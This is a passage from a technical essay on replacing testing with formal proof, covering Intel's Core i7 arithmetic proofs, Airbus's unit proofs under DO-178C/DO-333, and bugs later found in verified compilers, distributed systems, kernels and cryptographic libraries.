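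The checkers exposed many assumptions that were wrong or too restrictive. Engineers had arrived at these assumptions through failed proofs. When a proof failed, an engineer decided whether the cause was a bug in the design or an input that could never occur. If the engineer judged the input impossible, they added a constraint to exclude it and tried again. Each new constraint made the theorem easier to prove, but a mistaken one could exclude the inputs that triggered a real bug. A checker would reveal the mistake as soon as a simulated program produced one of those inputs. The team also made checkers for the internal constraints.

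Some checkers also tested neighboring parts of the processor. One group of proofs assumed that no microinstruction reads a register while another is still updating it. Checkers for that assumption could reveal when microcode, the built-in programs that carry out complex instructions, failed to wait for an update.

Whole-chip simulation is so slow that a checker finding no violations is limited evidence. If all the simulation amounts to three minutes of real running time, the 3/n rule supports only the claim that violations occur at most about once per minute. Intel's tests deliberately provoke difficult situations, so they are stronger evidence than three minutes of ordinary use, but they don't prove the environment constraints. Testing these constraints instead of the operands was still a good trade, because a rule about which microinstructions may follow each other involves far fewer cases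 than 2^160 pairs of operands, and ordinary simulated programs exercise it all the time.

Other methods covered the steps from the source code to the physical chip. Intel's engineers use equivalence checkers, which prove that two descriptions of a circuit behave identically, to compare the source code with the circuit schematics. *Formal Hardware Verification* (Seger, 2015) reports that by then all of a design went through this check before manufacture. Electrical and physical effects don't always match their models, so some can be found only by testing real chips. Kaivola and colleagues report no separate check on Forte, their proof system, so their proof relies on Forte being correct.

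### Five bugs that the proofs missed

Three bugs in the execution cluster reached the first manufactured chips, and Intel had to fix them before the chip was ready for sale.

One involved data that passed directly from the integer circuits to an instruction that stores floating-point numbers. If the data happened to represent negative infinity, the cluster wrongly signaled an exceptional event. The store instruction's specification had treated that signal as a don't-care, so the proof held whether or not the cluster raised it.

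Another bug involved the Core i7's ability to run two threads, or streams of instructions, at once. Each thread has a bit that records whether it is running 64-bit code. When both threads broadcast this bit at the same moment, the cluster stored one thread's value for both. The team had not yet done the proof for that logic when the design went to the factory.

In the last of the three, the processor reported the wrong error code when certain memory accesses crossed the edge of the valid address range, giving a general protection fault instead of a stack fault. The execution cluster had followed its agreed protocol with the memory cluster exactly, but the protocol gave the wrong result.

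Whole-chip simulation caught two more bugs before manufacture. In the first, the cluster flagged an exact result as inexact. The circuit and its specification both reused material from an earlier processor, and neither included an intended change, so the circuit matched an incorrect specification. In the second, reading certain built-in constants corrupted the outcome of the comparison that followed. The proof that would have found this bug was unfinished.

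Three of the five bugs therefore came from incorrect specifications and two from proofs that were not ready in time. None came from a false environment constraint or an error in the proof tool. Kaivola and colleagues conclude that no bug escaped because their methodology failed. That is generous, since writing specifications was part of the methodology. They also say that mechanically comparing the specifications with the reference model used in simulation would probably have exposed at least two of the three specification errors. Coverage tests make that comparison as a side effect, because they run the circuit against the reference model. Replacing the tests with proofs gave the team much better coverage of operands but removed an independent check on what the microinstructions were supposed to do. The team later looked for ways to link its specifications more closely to those used in simulation.

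The execution cluster's three escaped bugs were still the fewest of any Core i7 cluster. The other clusters relied mainly on simulation, so this is evidence that proof did at least as well, though the comparison wasn't controlled. Kaivola and colleagues don't give the other clusters' numbers, and arithmetic is easier to specify than memory traffic or instruction scheduling. The execution cluster had also benefited from proofs on several earlier processors.

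### Why the proofs had to replace coverage testing outright

The project took about twenty person-years, with five to eight people working on it at any time. The team was about the same size as one that tests a cluster by simulation, or slightly larger. Repeating the proofs on each new version of the design took only a fraction of the computing time of a normal set of simulations.

Kaivola and colleagues give four requirements for replacing simulation with proof. Proof must work on blocks of the same size as simulation does and address every aspect of the design that simulation would have addressed. It must also connect with the simulation material around it, as the checkers did, and give results quickly enough to be useful while the design is changing. They say the two unfinished proofs didn't meet the last requirement because the team was still working out its methods for control circuits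 while doing the proofs. Elsewhere, the team could reuse methods and code from earlier processors.

"Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation" argues that proving part of a cluster and testing the rest saves little, because coverage testing relies on its side effects. If engineers prove that additions are correct and stop testing them, they also lose whatever those tests would have revealed by accident about nearby circuits. To keep that benefit, they have to run nearly all the tests they would have run without the proof.

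If a team adds proof to a complete program of testing, the tests find most of the bugs first. The few that remain are in obscure cases that only a thorough and costly proof would reach. A small amount of proof then finds nothing new and a large amount finds little, so managers see a poor return either way.

The argument against mixing is probably too strong as a general rule. On the Core 2, the processor before the Core i7, Intel reduced testing in areas that proofs covered, so partial savings were possible. The argument is most convincing within a single block, where everything interacts. It does not apply to whole-chip simulation, which Intel kept and which caught two of the five missed bugs. Météor's engineers similarly dropped unit tests but kept functional tests of the finished software.

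### Later processors

Intel kept using the method. By 2015, Seger was describing complete proofs of more than 3,000 microinstructions as routine and as the main check on the execution cluster before manufacture. By 2022, a typical cluster had more than 5,000 microinstructions, and Kaivola and Bar Kama write that symbolic simulation had verified the arithmetic and other data circuits in every Core execution engine since 2005. Reusing proofs made this practical. According to O'Leary, many of the proofs derive from those for the Pentium 4, and the effort of the first proof matters less than the effort of redoing it for each new design.

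The proofs also found bugs early. Recent Core processors can calculate with 16-bit floating-point numbers, which are more compact than older formats. For these, Kaivola and Bar Kama could check even division without splitting the circuit into stages. One bug they found was in an instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third. For one set of inputs, the exact answer is −(1 − 2^−12) × 2^−14. The circuit should have rounded this to −2^−14, the smallest number of normal precision, but it returned zero. A finished chip could try all 2^48 combinations of three 16-bit inputs in about 30 hours at one per cycle. A simulator would be far too slow to do this, and fixing a bug after manufacture costs far more than fixing it before.

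The method has spread less easily to other parts of the chip. O'Leary observes that arithmetic has clear mathematical specifications, while engineers describe most other functions with English text, tables and diagrams. He adds that every specification needs a sufficiently accurate environment model, and that the effort of writing one limits the use of formal methods.

### Data leaks after Spectre and Meltdown

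In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attacks that steal data from modern processors. A processor often starts work before determining whether that work should run, then discards the results if it should not. The attacks recover secrets from traces the discarded work leaves, especially in timing. Functional proofs offered no protection because the final results were correct.

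Don't-cares, cases where the specification accepts any result, were part of the problem. The specification for loading data from memory typically requires the result to be the value in memory if the access is allowed, and treats the result as a don't-care otherwise. A circuit that fetches a forbidden secret and passes it on while reporting an error meets that specification. Meltdown exploited this kind of behavior.

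Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), in *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation*, looked for similar gaps in the execution cluster of a later Core processor. The cluster cannot distinguish secret data from ordinary data, so they used a stricter property, which requires the result of every microinstruction to depend only on that microinstruction's own source data. The existing proofs already guarantee this where the specification defines the whole result, but old data can end up in the result where the specification contains don't-cares.

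They illustrate the danger with a 16-bit circuit that can also do 8-bit operations. The circuit saves power by stopping the clock for the upper eight bits during an 8-bit operation. Suppose a 16-bit operation handles the hexadecimal value 215A and an 8-bit operation follows. The lower half of the second result is correct, but the upper half still contains 21, left over from the first operation. No functional test would catch this, because the upper half is a don't-care in an 8-bit operation.

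Symbolic simulation makes such leaks easy to spot because every name shows where and when a value entered the circuit. The researchers collected the names in each result's formula and flagged any that did not belong to the microinstruction's sources. They also flagged every X, since an unknown value could have come from anywhere. They did not need to know the correct result, so they could check don't-cares without writing a specification for them.

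Bar Kama and Kaivola applied the check to the roughly 2,000 microinstructions that use the cluster's main result wires. The specifications completely defined 89.4% of these. Another 8.4% had don't-cares but passed the check, and the remaining 2.2%, or about 44 microinstructions, failed. In about two months, they traced these failures to several previously unknown ways data could leak and reproduced the leaks in ordinary simulation. Intel dealt with the leaks during the design project, and Bar Kama and Kaivola say none leads to a security violation visible to users of the final product. They did not examine the wiring that carries results directly from one microinstruction to the next.

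The most secure repair is to define the missing value, for example as zero, because the ordinary proofs then cover it. Clearing the old data after each operation also works, but either change can increase power use or chip area. If designers can't change the circuit, they can ensure that microcode never uses the leaking microinstruction in a way an attacker could exploit. Bar Kama and Kaivola consider this the weakest option because it relies on an assumption about the microcode that their proof tools can't check and that a later microcode change could make false.

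## Airbus's unit proofs and the aviation rule that accepts them

In 2002 Airbus began to use proof instead of unit tests on part of the software for the A380, and it later did the same on the A400M military transport and the A350 airliner. Airbus kept writing in C, an ordinary programming language, and proved one C function at a time, whereas Matra's engineers had written the Météor software in a language designed for proof. In *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* (2006), Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris report that the switch to proof affected only the design phase and the unit tests.

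The proved part was small. Baudin, Delmas and colleagues put it at 30,000 lines in *Proving Temporal Properties at Code Level for Basic Operators of Control/Command Programs*, while *Formal Verification of Critical Aerospace Software* (2012) puts the A380's avionics at more than 100 million. But the code was important because it was part of the A380's Flight Control and Guidance Unit, according to *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods*.

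Airbus turned to unit proofs mainly to cut costs. It runs unit tests on hardware that can execute the same compiled code as the aircraft's computer. Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues explain in *Formalise to automate* that engineers traditionally worked out every test and expected result by hand from an informal description of the function, and other engineers then reviewed the tests. By 2018 verification made up about 70% of the cost of developing this software. Airbus had tried a proof tool called Caveat in the 1990s. In *Applying Formal Proof Techniques to Avionics Software*, Randimbivololona, Souyris and colleagues (1999) used it to show that a function switches on at least one of its ten outputs for every combination of its 32 on-off inputs, of which there are more than four billion. On another function, which checks files before an onboard computer loads them, they estimated that proof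 saved about 20% of the time.

### Proving a delay function

Caveat came from the CEA, France's atomic energy commission. To use it, an engineer writes a contract for each function, with preconditions that must be true when the program calls the function and postconditions that must be true when the function finishes. At Airbus these contracts express the low-level requirements, the detailed design from which a programmer writes the code.

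Baudin and colleagues work through a function that turns on an output only after its input has been on for long enough, so that a brief flicker has no effect. The program runs in a loop, once per tick of a clock. E1 is the input, S1 is the output and E2 is the delay in ticks. S1 must be on when E1 is on now and was also on at each of the previous E2 ticks, and off otherwise. The code is short:

```
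if (E1) count++;
else    count = 0;
S1 = (count > E2);
```

With a delay of 2, an input that comes on at tick 1 gives counts of 1, 2 and 3, so the output comes on at tick 3.

For the proof, let N be the number of ticks in a row, up to the previous one, for which the input has been on. The postcondition is that S1 is on exactly when E1 is on and N is at least E2. Caveat starts from this postcondition and moves backwards through the code. At each instruction it computes the weakest condition that must hold beforehand for the postcondition to hold at the end:

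```
after the last line:              S1 is on  ⇔  E1 is on and N >= E2
before the last line:           count > E2  ⇔  E1 is on and N >= E2
at the start, if E1 is on:  count + 1 > E2  ⇔  N >= E2
at the start, if E1 is off:         0 > E2  is false
```

Moving back over the last line replaces S1 with the expression the line assigns to it. Moving back over the "if" replaces count with count + 1 or with 0, depending on the branch. That leaves only conditions on the starting values. When the input is off, the condition holds as long as the delay isn't negative, so the engineer adds E2 ≥ 0 as a precondition. When the input is on, it holds if count equals N, because for whole numbers N + 1 > E2 means the same as N ≥ E2. If the programmer had typed >= instead of > in the last line, this condition would be false when N is one less than E2. Caveat would then report the formula it could not prove,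 and an engineer could derive a counterexample from it.

Baudin and colleagues still had to show that count equals N at every tick. They used an invariant, as Intel did for its control circuits. Count and N are both zero at the first tick, and each run of the function either adds one to both or resets both. This argument assumes that the memory has already been set to zero and that the program calls the function exactly once per tick. If the program called it twice per tick, the output would come on in about half the proper time.

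The proof also treats count as a number that can grow without limit. *From 80% to 99%* (Correnson and Souyris, 2017) lists the absence of run-time errors, including overflows, among the assumptions behind Caveat's proofs. At 100 ticks per second, a 32-bit count would overflow after the input had been on for about 248 days, and a 16-bit count after less than six minutes. On most processors, the count would then jump to a large negative number, and the output would go off while the input was still on. Engineers must therefore rule out overflow by some other means.

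### What Airbus still tested

A unit proof covers one function. When that function calls another, the tool replaces the called function with a stand-in (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*). The proof therefore cannot reveal that a programmer misunderstood what the called function does. Météor's proofs did cover such misunderstandings between proved components, which is why Matra could drop many integration tests as well. Airbus was researching a similar "integration proof" in 2009, but Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, still describe integration as something to check by testing.

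Airbus also wrote its high-level requirements, which describe what the program as a whole should do, in informal language. A tool can't prove that code meets a requirement with no mathematical form, so engineers checked these requirements with integration tests. These tests also covered timing and hardware behavior. Airbus used analysis tools to calculate upper limits on running time and memory use, but it did not regard the tools as an alternative to testing.

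Souyris and colleagues give another reason for keeping many tests. A new aircraft usually has new flight control computers as well as new software. Running many tests on the real computers also exposes hardware defects, so each test replaced by a proof means one less chance to find them.

Unit tests also test the compiler, whereas Caveat analyzes only the C code. Airbus therefore analyzed the machine code that its compiler produced, including the effect of the compiler's settings, to make sure that the properties proved for the C code still held after compilation. Moy and Ledinot recommend coding rules that forbid constructs with complicated translations, and compiler settings that preserve the program's branches and loops, so that an engineer can trace each piece of machine code back to the C that produced it. They report that unit proof took less effort than unit testing even with this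 extra work, particularly because it made maintenance easier.

In *Formal program verification in avionics certification*, Moy (2017) proposes a different check for SPARK, a language that Moy's employer, AdaCore, develops for writing provable programs. SPARK contracts can run as part of the program. If engineers switch them on during integration tests, a compiler error that changes what a function does will very probably make its contract fail. They then repeat the tests with the contracts off and compare the outputs, in case the contracts affected the program.

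### DO-178C and its formal methods supplement

Airliner software has to satisfy DO-178, a standard that sets objectives for every step from the requirements to the compiled program. Version B, from 1992, mentioned formal methods briefly but provided only for tests as a way to check compiled code, so Airbus had to persuade the certification authorities to accept unit proof as an alternative. Version C, issued in late 2011, has a supplement called DO-333 that explicitly allows proof to replace some tests.

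Testing had served aviation well, so the argument for unit proof was more about cost than safety. Moy and Ledinot write that since version B appeared, nobody had attributed a death to software that failed to implement its requirements correctly. They also say that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development.

Companies that wanted to use proof helped write the new rule. Hervé Delseny of Airbus and Emmanuel Ledinot of Dassault-Aviation, a French aircraft maker, both took part, and both co-wrote the 2013 article that reports how well proof worked at their companies. They knew what was practical but were not independent.

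In *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, Brown, Delseny and colleagues describe the conditions in the 2010 draft. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, the method must be sound, and engineers must justify all their assumptions. If they translate an informal requirement into mathematics, they must review or analyze the translation to check that it is faithful. They can count a proof about source code as evidence about the compiled program only if they also show that compilation preserves the proved property. In every case, they must still run some tests on the compiled program.

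Proof tools also need approval. Souyris and colleagues report that under version B this meant running the tool on representative cases and checking that it gave the expected results. Airbus therefore relied partly on tests to establish that Caveat was sound.

### Four substitutes for structural coverage

Engineers who test a program under DO-178 must also show that they have tested it enough. They check that every requirement has tests, then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the program's structure those tests exercised. For the most critical software, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome on its own. If some code never runs during the tests, either a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code has no use in the aircraft's current configuration.

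Structural coverage has no meaning for a proof, because a proof covers every path through the code even when the requirement is very weak. Suppose the contract for the delay function required only that the output be off whenever the input is off. Caveat would prove this for all inputs, however wrong the delay was. A tester with the same requirement might try only inputs that are off, but coverage analysis would show that `count++` had never run, and someone would ask what it was for.

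DO-333 replaces structural coverage with four activities. One is to verify each requirement completely, which a proof does, and justify every assumption the proof makes. For the delay function, engineers would have to show that memory starts at zero, that the program calls the function once per tick and that count never overflows. Brahmi and colleagues describe how Airbus later automated much of this work. A tool called Astrée calculates the values that variables can take across a whole program to show that arithmetic cannot overflow. Another tool, Fluctuat, shows that rounding errors are small enough for proofs to treat floating-point numbers as real numbers. Reviewers still had to check some preconditions by hand.

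Engineers must also show that the set of requirements is complete, meaning that it specifies an output for every input condition and an input condition for every output. Baudin and colleagues divided the delay function's behavior into three cases: the input is off, is on but has not been on for long enough, or has been on for long enough. Caveat proved that one case always applies and that no two apply at once. The nearly empty contract would fail this check because it has no case for an input that is on. At Airbus, someone also reads each contract to confirm that it gives every output a value in every case. If engineers cannot demonstrate completeness, the draft that Brown and colleagues describe requires them to return to structural coverage.

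Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods cannot detect all missing requirements. Suppose the delay is two seconds, and a loose connection makes a sensor drop out for one tick every second. The count keeps returning to zero, so the output never comes on, even if the crew needs the warning. The contract covers this situation and the code obeys it, but nobody wrote a requirement for faulty connections. Moy and Ledinot add that errors in systems already in service tend to be in the requirements rather than the code. At Intel, too, three of the five bugs that the proofs missed came from incorrect specifications.

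Another of the four activities checks for unintended data flow. A function's results must depend only on data the design allows. Caveat works out these dependencies from the C code, and engineers compare them with the design. If the delay function also changed a variable belonging to another part of the program, its postcondition about S1 would still be true, but the comparison would expose the change.

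Finally, engineers must look for extraneous code, which corresponds to no requirement. Some of this code can never run, and proof is a poor way to find it because any claim about what happens after an unreachable line runs is trivially true. No tool can decide for every program whether a given line is reachable. Moy and Ledinot explain that a tool with few enough false alarms to be useful would miss some extraneous code, and DO-178C does not allow unsound tools. DO-333 therefore requires people to find such code by review or non-formal analysis. At Airbus, an independent reviewer reads the source to find unreachable code, while the other three activities deal with code that can run.

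### Dassault's proofs about abnormal inputs

Since 2004 Dassault-Aviation has experimented with proofs of robustness, which show that software keeps working correctly under abnormal conditions. It applied them to the flight control software of its Falcon business jets. A program generates this software from diagrams, in units of about 50,000 lines of C. The diagrams contain a few hundred assertions, statements that must stay true even when the inputs are abnormal. About 90% of these assertions limit the range of a number.

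Moy and Ledinot report that abstract interpretation proved about 85% of the assertions. This method follows ranges of possible values through a program instead of individual values. If x is between −10 and 10, then x + 5 is between −5 and 15. Engineers cover abnormal inputs by giving the tool wider starting ranges. Ranges can lose information, however. A tool that multiplies x by x without recording that the two factors are equal gets a range from −100 to 100, so it cannot show that the square is never negative. For the assertions this method could not prove, Dassault used a tool that, like Caveat, works backwards from the result.

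This work mostly replaced human analysis, although the article presents it as a replacement for robustness testing. Dassault had already decided that tests designed to break the assertions would be costly and inconclusive, so its engineers had argued by hand, for each release, that no input could break them. That took about a person-month per release. Setting up the proofs takes about as long, but the company can rerun them, so it saves about a person-month on each later release.

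### Unit proof becomes the normal method at Airbus

By 2010 Caveat was obsolete, and Airbus turned to Frama-C, a newer set of tools from the CEA. Correnson and Souyris report that Caveat was proving 96% of its goals automatically, whereas Frama-C proved fewer than half in an early trial in 2011. The two tools were about equal by 2014.

Airbus also redesigned its development process so that the same contract can serve for a proof or a test. Software translates the contract either into input for Frama-C or into a test program that checks the postconditions as the function runs. According to Brahmi and colleagues, engineers choose between proof and testing for each function, even within one module. Kaivola and colleagues had argued against mixing the two methods at Intel because tests also check nearby circuits by accident. An Airbus unit test runs one function with stand-ins for the surrounding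 code, so it checks little of the rest of the program and Airbus loses less by replacing it with a proof. Airbus has begun using a formally verified compiler, which removes the need to trace machine code back to the C by hand.

*Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* (Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, 2019) gives the most recent figures. After two years, about 60 developers had used the new process on three products that contained 3,315 C functions and 230 assembly routines. They proved 98.5% of the C functions and tested the others. The proof tools do not handle assembly, so they proved about 92% of all functions and routines. Engineers had to write loop invariants for 10% of the C functions and finish some of the proofs interactively for 2.3%. The certification authority had accepted the development plans, and Airbus had made the process mandatory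 for all new avionics software it develops in-house.

Other companies were slow to use DO-333. NASA commissioned the study behind *DO-333 Case Studies* in 2012 because it expected the industry to need more guidance. In February 2017 Moy wrote that no one had yet acknowledged using the supplement in a certification project, and attributed this to a lack of agreement about how to apply it.

The Airbus figures show how much its engineers proved and how little help the tools needed. Unlike Intel's, they do not count the errors later found in proved functions, so it is harder to judge how much was lost by dropping the unit tests.

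According to the 2019 account, developers also sometimes write the code first and the contract afterwards. A contract based on finished code can repeat the code's mistakes, and the proof will then succeed despite them. This risk is especially high at Airbus because its low-level requirements are detailed down to individual function calls and reads of hardware registers. Under the old process, a tester had to work out the expected results separately and might have noticed the mistake. Now software generates the expected results from the contract, even for functions that Airbus still tests. Airbus plans to check the process more strictly and give contract reviewers better checklists.

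## Errors found in systems that had been proved correct

Airbus's published figures do not show how often its proved functions later turned out to be wrong. Better information exists for some other proved systems, because outsiders searched them for errors and published what they found.

### A verified compiler under random testing

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it generates behaves as the source program specifies. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it and ten other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011).

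Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs. The C standard lists 191 kinds of mistake, such as overflowing a signed integer, that leave a program with no defined meaning, and 52 cases in which the compiler may choose between several behaviors. Csmith has to avoid writing programs that depend on any of these, because two correct compilers could disagree about the result. Each program ends by printing a checksum of its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums. A compiler that disagreed with the majority was probably wrong, so the researchers could find errors without knowing the right answer in advance.

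Majority voting fails if several compilers make the same mistake, as the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment often did. Yang's team never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output. Their explanation is that most compiler bugs occur in the stages that optimize an internal form of the program, and that this form differs a lot between compilers.

Researchers testing compilers reported more than 325 bugs in three years, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on at least one valid program and silently produced wrong code for another. One version of GCC miscompiled a function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255, so the function returned true. Each commercial compiler produced wrong code within a few hours of testing.

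CompCert also produced wrong code. Its code for `-1 <= (1 && x)` gave 0 (false), although the comparison is always true because the right-hand side is always 0 or 1. The compiler had apparently treated −1 as an unsigned number, about 4.3 billion. This bug and five like it were in the front end, which reads the C program and was not covered by the proof. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to C's implicit conversions between number types.

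Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. A PowerPC instruction that reserves memory has a 16-bit field for the amount, which cannot hold a value below −32,768. The model omitted this limit, so the proof did not rule out the instruction CompCert generated with a value of −44,432. The assembler, which runs next, rejected it.

Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's optimizing stages, although it found them there in every other compiler it tested. The researchers spent about six years of processor time (some 52,000 hours) on the search. By the 3/n rule, that supports an upper bound of about one such bug per 17,500 hours of this kind of testing. The evidence is unusually good because they had designed Csmith to target exactly these stages, but it covers only the C that Csmith could generate, which excluded floating-point numbers, recursion and dynamic memory. John Regehr,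 a member of the team, later wrote in a blog post that anyone who wants confidence in CompCert must either check details such as its formal accounts of C and of the processor, or find another approach, such as comparing it with other compilers.

### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several computers, and the copies have to stay consistent when machines crash or the network loses messages. The proofs cover both the protocols the computers use to coordinate and the code that implements those protocols.

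The researchers read the code and the specifications, and ran the systems with a tool that duplicated and reordered messages, interrupted disk writes and faked operating-system errors. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They found 16 bugs in total.

| Where the error lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved code that connects the system to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before the new one was safely on disk |
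| Specification | 2 | A check in a Chapar client program tested a condition that was always true |
| Tools that run the proofs | 3 | IronFleet's build program reported success when the prover had crashed |

Most of the bugs in the connecting code came from wrong assumptions about the environment it ran in. Verdi's server relied on a single call to the operating system to return a client's whole request. Networks often deliver a request in pieces, and the server crashed when they did.

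One of the 11 errors is hard to classify. When a machine falls behind, a Verdi function lists the entries the machine has missed by calling itself once for each entry. With more than 500,000 entries, the calls used up their available memory and the server crashed. The tool had generated this function from proved code, and the list would have been correct, but the proof did not cover memory use. Fonseca's team counted the crash as an error in the connecting code, though a customer would probably call it a failure of the proved code.

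IronFleet's specification did not require the server to execute each request exactly once. If the network duplicated a message, a server that met the specification could pay the same bill twice. The actual code prevented this, but when the researchers disabled the protection by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the gap and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness did not include exactly-once execution. Either way, a user who had relied on the proof and stopped testing for duplicates would have had no protection against the seven-line change.

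The table understates the fault in IronFleet's build program. The system shipped with a 64-bit prover and 32-bit libraries, so the prover could not start, and the build program then accepted anything, including programs with false assertions. Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the core of the provers, the part that does the reasoning, but they did not focus on it. They recommend routinely checking that the tools reject false claims.

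They found no errors in the protocols, although they looked for them specifically and spent more than eight months on the search. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four unproved systems of the same general kind, and each had protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unproved systems are much larger and have many more users. Still, a proof of the protocol would not have addressed most of the sampled bugs. Only 12 of the 555, about 2%, were in protocols, while 70% were in storage and management tools.

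### The informal argument behind the Ariane 5 failure

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. Its navigation software, reused from Ariane 4, had tried to convert a 64-bit floating-point number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, whose maximum value is 32,767. The number was too large, and the navigation unit shut down. The backup unit, running the same software, had just failed in the same way. The main computer then interpreted diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to an extreme angle.

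According to the official inquiry, the programmers had identified seven conversions that could overflow, protected four of them and left three unprotected to save processing time. They reasoned that the three values were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was an engineering argument about Ariane 4's flight path, not a formal proof. It was right for Ariane 4 but did not hold for Ariane 5, which gained horizontal speed about five times as quickly.

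A tool such as Caveat would have needed a precondition that the number is at most 32,767 to prove the conversion safe. Writing down this precondition would have made the assumption easier to find when the software moved to a new rocket. But the proof would have succeeded for both Ariane 4 and Ariane 5, so somebody would still have had to compare the precondition with the new flight path. The inquiry found that nobody had tested the navigation unit on Ariane 5's expected trajectory, and that such a test would have exposed the fault.

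### What the seL4 proofs assume

The developers of the seL4 operating system kernel publish the assumptions behind their proof so that users know what they still have to check. In 2009 they assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were correct.

The current list, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, is more detailed. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of boot code are correct. They also assume that the kernel correctly manages its caches, which hold copies of recently used data and address translations, and that no device overwrites the kernel. Many disk and network devices write to memory without going through the processor, so their drivers need their own proofs.

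The developers acknowledge that one part of the argument is weaker. The kernel's own memory accesses pass through the address translation that it controls, so a mistake there could invalidate the proof's model of memory. They proved that the kernel meets a list of conditions meant to prevent this, but people wrote the list, and the proof tool cannot check whether it is complete. The proof that secrets do not leak also excludes leaks through timing, which Spectre and Meltdown exploited.

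For some types of processor, the proof no longer assumes that the compiler and linker are correct, because an automatic tool now proves that the compiled kernel matches the C code. The proof still assumes that the boot code is correct. The developers proved an earlier version of the boot code correct, but that proof does not cover the present code. They rely on thorough manual review for these low-level parts.

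### A proof with a more detailed machine

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) moved most of these assumptions into the model. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used AI agents to write a proof about xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel, in a framework they call MachCSL. The proof is about the bytes of the compiled kernel, so it covers the assembly and boot code and does not depend on the compiler. The model starts from the official description of a RISC-V processor core, written in the Sail language, and adds shared memory, serial ports, an interrupt controller and a disk that writes directly to memory. In the model, eight cores run at once and the power can fail at any moment.

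Their main theorem concerns what appears on the console. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system may print only `hello world` or one of a few error messages. It may also print nothing, since the theorem does not guarantee that the system ever makes progress. The theorem also does not rule out leaks of secret data from one program to another.

The work exposed ten bugs in the kernel and one in a user program. Two of them were in areas that seL4's developers leave to manual review. xv6 did not clear old instructions from the processor's cache after loading a new program, so a core could run instructions from an earlier one. The boot code also failed to turn on a feature that the RISC-V specification leaves off at startup. xv6's developers had tested it only on QEMU, a program that imitates the hardware and starts with the feature on.

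The trusted base had errors as well. In the official processor model, one core could accidentally restore a memory mapping that another core had just deleted. Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed this error because they could not finish a proof. An error that made the model better behaved than the real processor would have made the proofs easier, with no sign of a problem. When they later moved the work to Lean, a different proof system, an agent found a mistake in the tool that translates the processor model into it. For a condition of the form "A and B", the translated model evaluated B even when A was false, which matters if evaluating B has side effects.

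To look for errors in the model that proofs would not reveal, the researchers wrote 77 test cases and ran them on QEMU and, where the hardware allowed, on a real RISC-V board and a simulated processor design. They then tried to prove that the model allowed every result they had observed. They found 35 discrepancies. Many did not matter to xv6, but two undermined the theorem. The model's disk finished requests in the order it received them, whereas QEMU's could reorder them. The model also assumed that all cores see changes to memory in a single agreed order, but the tests showed that they need not. Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed the model in both cases and had to revise proofs.

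In *A Complete Formal Semantics of x86-64 User-Level Instruction Set Architecture* (2019), Dasgupta, Park and colleagues modeled 3,155 instruction variants and compared the model with a real processor on more than 7,000 test inputs. They found errors in Intel's reference manual and in earlier formal models.

MachCSL still relies on the processor model and its translation, on the proof checker, on a script that copies the kernel's bytes into the proof, and on the researchers' models of memory, devices and power failure. The memory model lets cores reorder reads but not writes, whereas the RISC-V standard allows some reordering of both. The proof checker can check nearly all of the development's 1.6 million lines, but somebody still has to understand the main theorem, whose meaning depends on about 4,600 lines of definitions plus 21,000 lines of processor model.

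A mistake in those definitions nearly went unnoticed. Near the end of the project, the researchers asked an agent to confirm that all the work was complete, and it replied that one part was not. The theorem about surviving power failures assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it would have held even for a kernel that ruined the user's files whenever the power went out. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full.

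### Cryptographic code whose proofs nobody ran

Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, looks back on nine years of HACL*, a cryptographic library whose code runs in Firefox and Linux. The library has 135,000 lines of C and assembly generated from proved source code, and 1,800 lines of unproved supporting C, little more than 1% of the total. Its developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found errors in the unproved code, for instance on processors that store the bytes of a number in a different order. Bhargavan helped build HACL* and doesn't give exact counts, so this is an insider's summary.

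Bhargavan is also chief research scientist at Cryspen, which develops a newer library called libcrux. Symbolic Software (2026), a security company, criticized Cryspen over an error in unverified code for processors that lack certain built-in instructions. The code passed the wrong arguments, which corrupted the results of a hash function. Bhargavan, who had written the code, explained that the test machines never ran it. On February 12, 2026, Bhargavan wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code.

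Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) replied with three. One concerns ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys, which compresses numbers and later expands them. To expand a d-bit number x, the program multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2^d and rounds. The usual way to round is to add half the divisor before dividing and then drop the remainder. The specification instead added 1,664, which is the right amount for compression, where the divisor is 3,329. With d = 1 and x = 1, the two versions give

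```
program:        (3329 + 1) / 2     =  1665
specification:  (3329 + 1664) / 2  =  2496  (remainder dropped)
```

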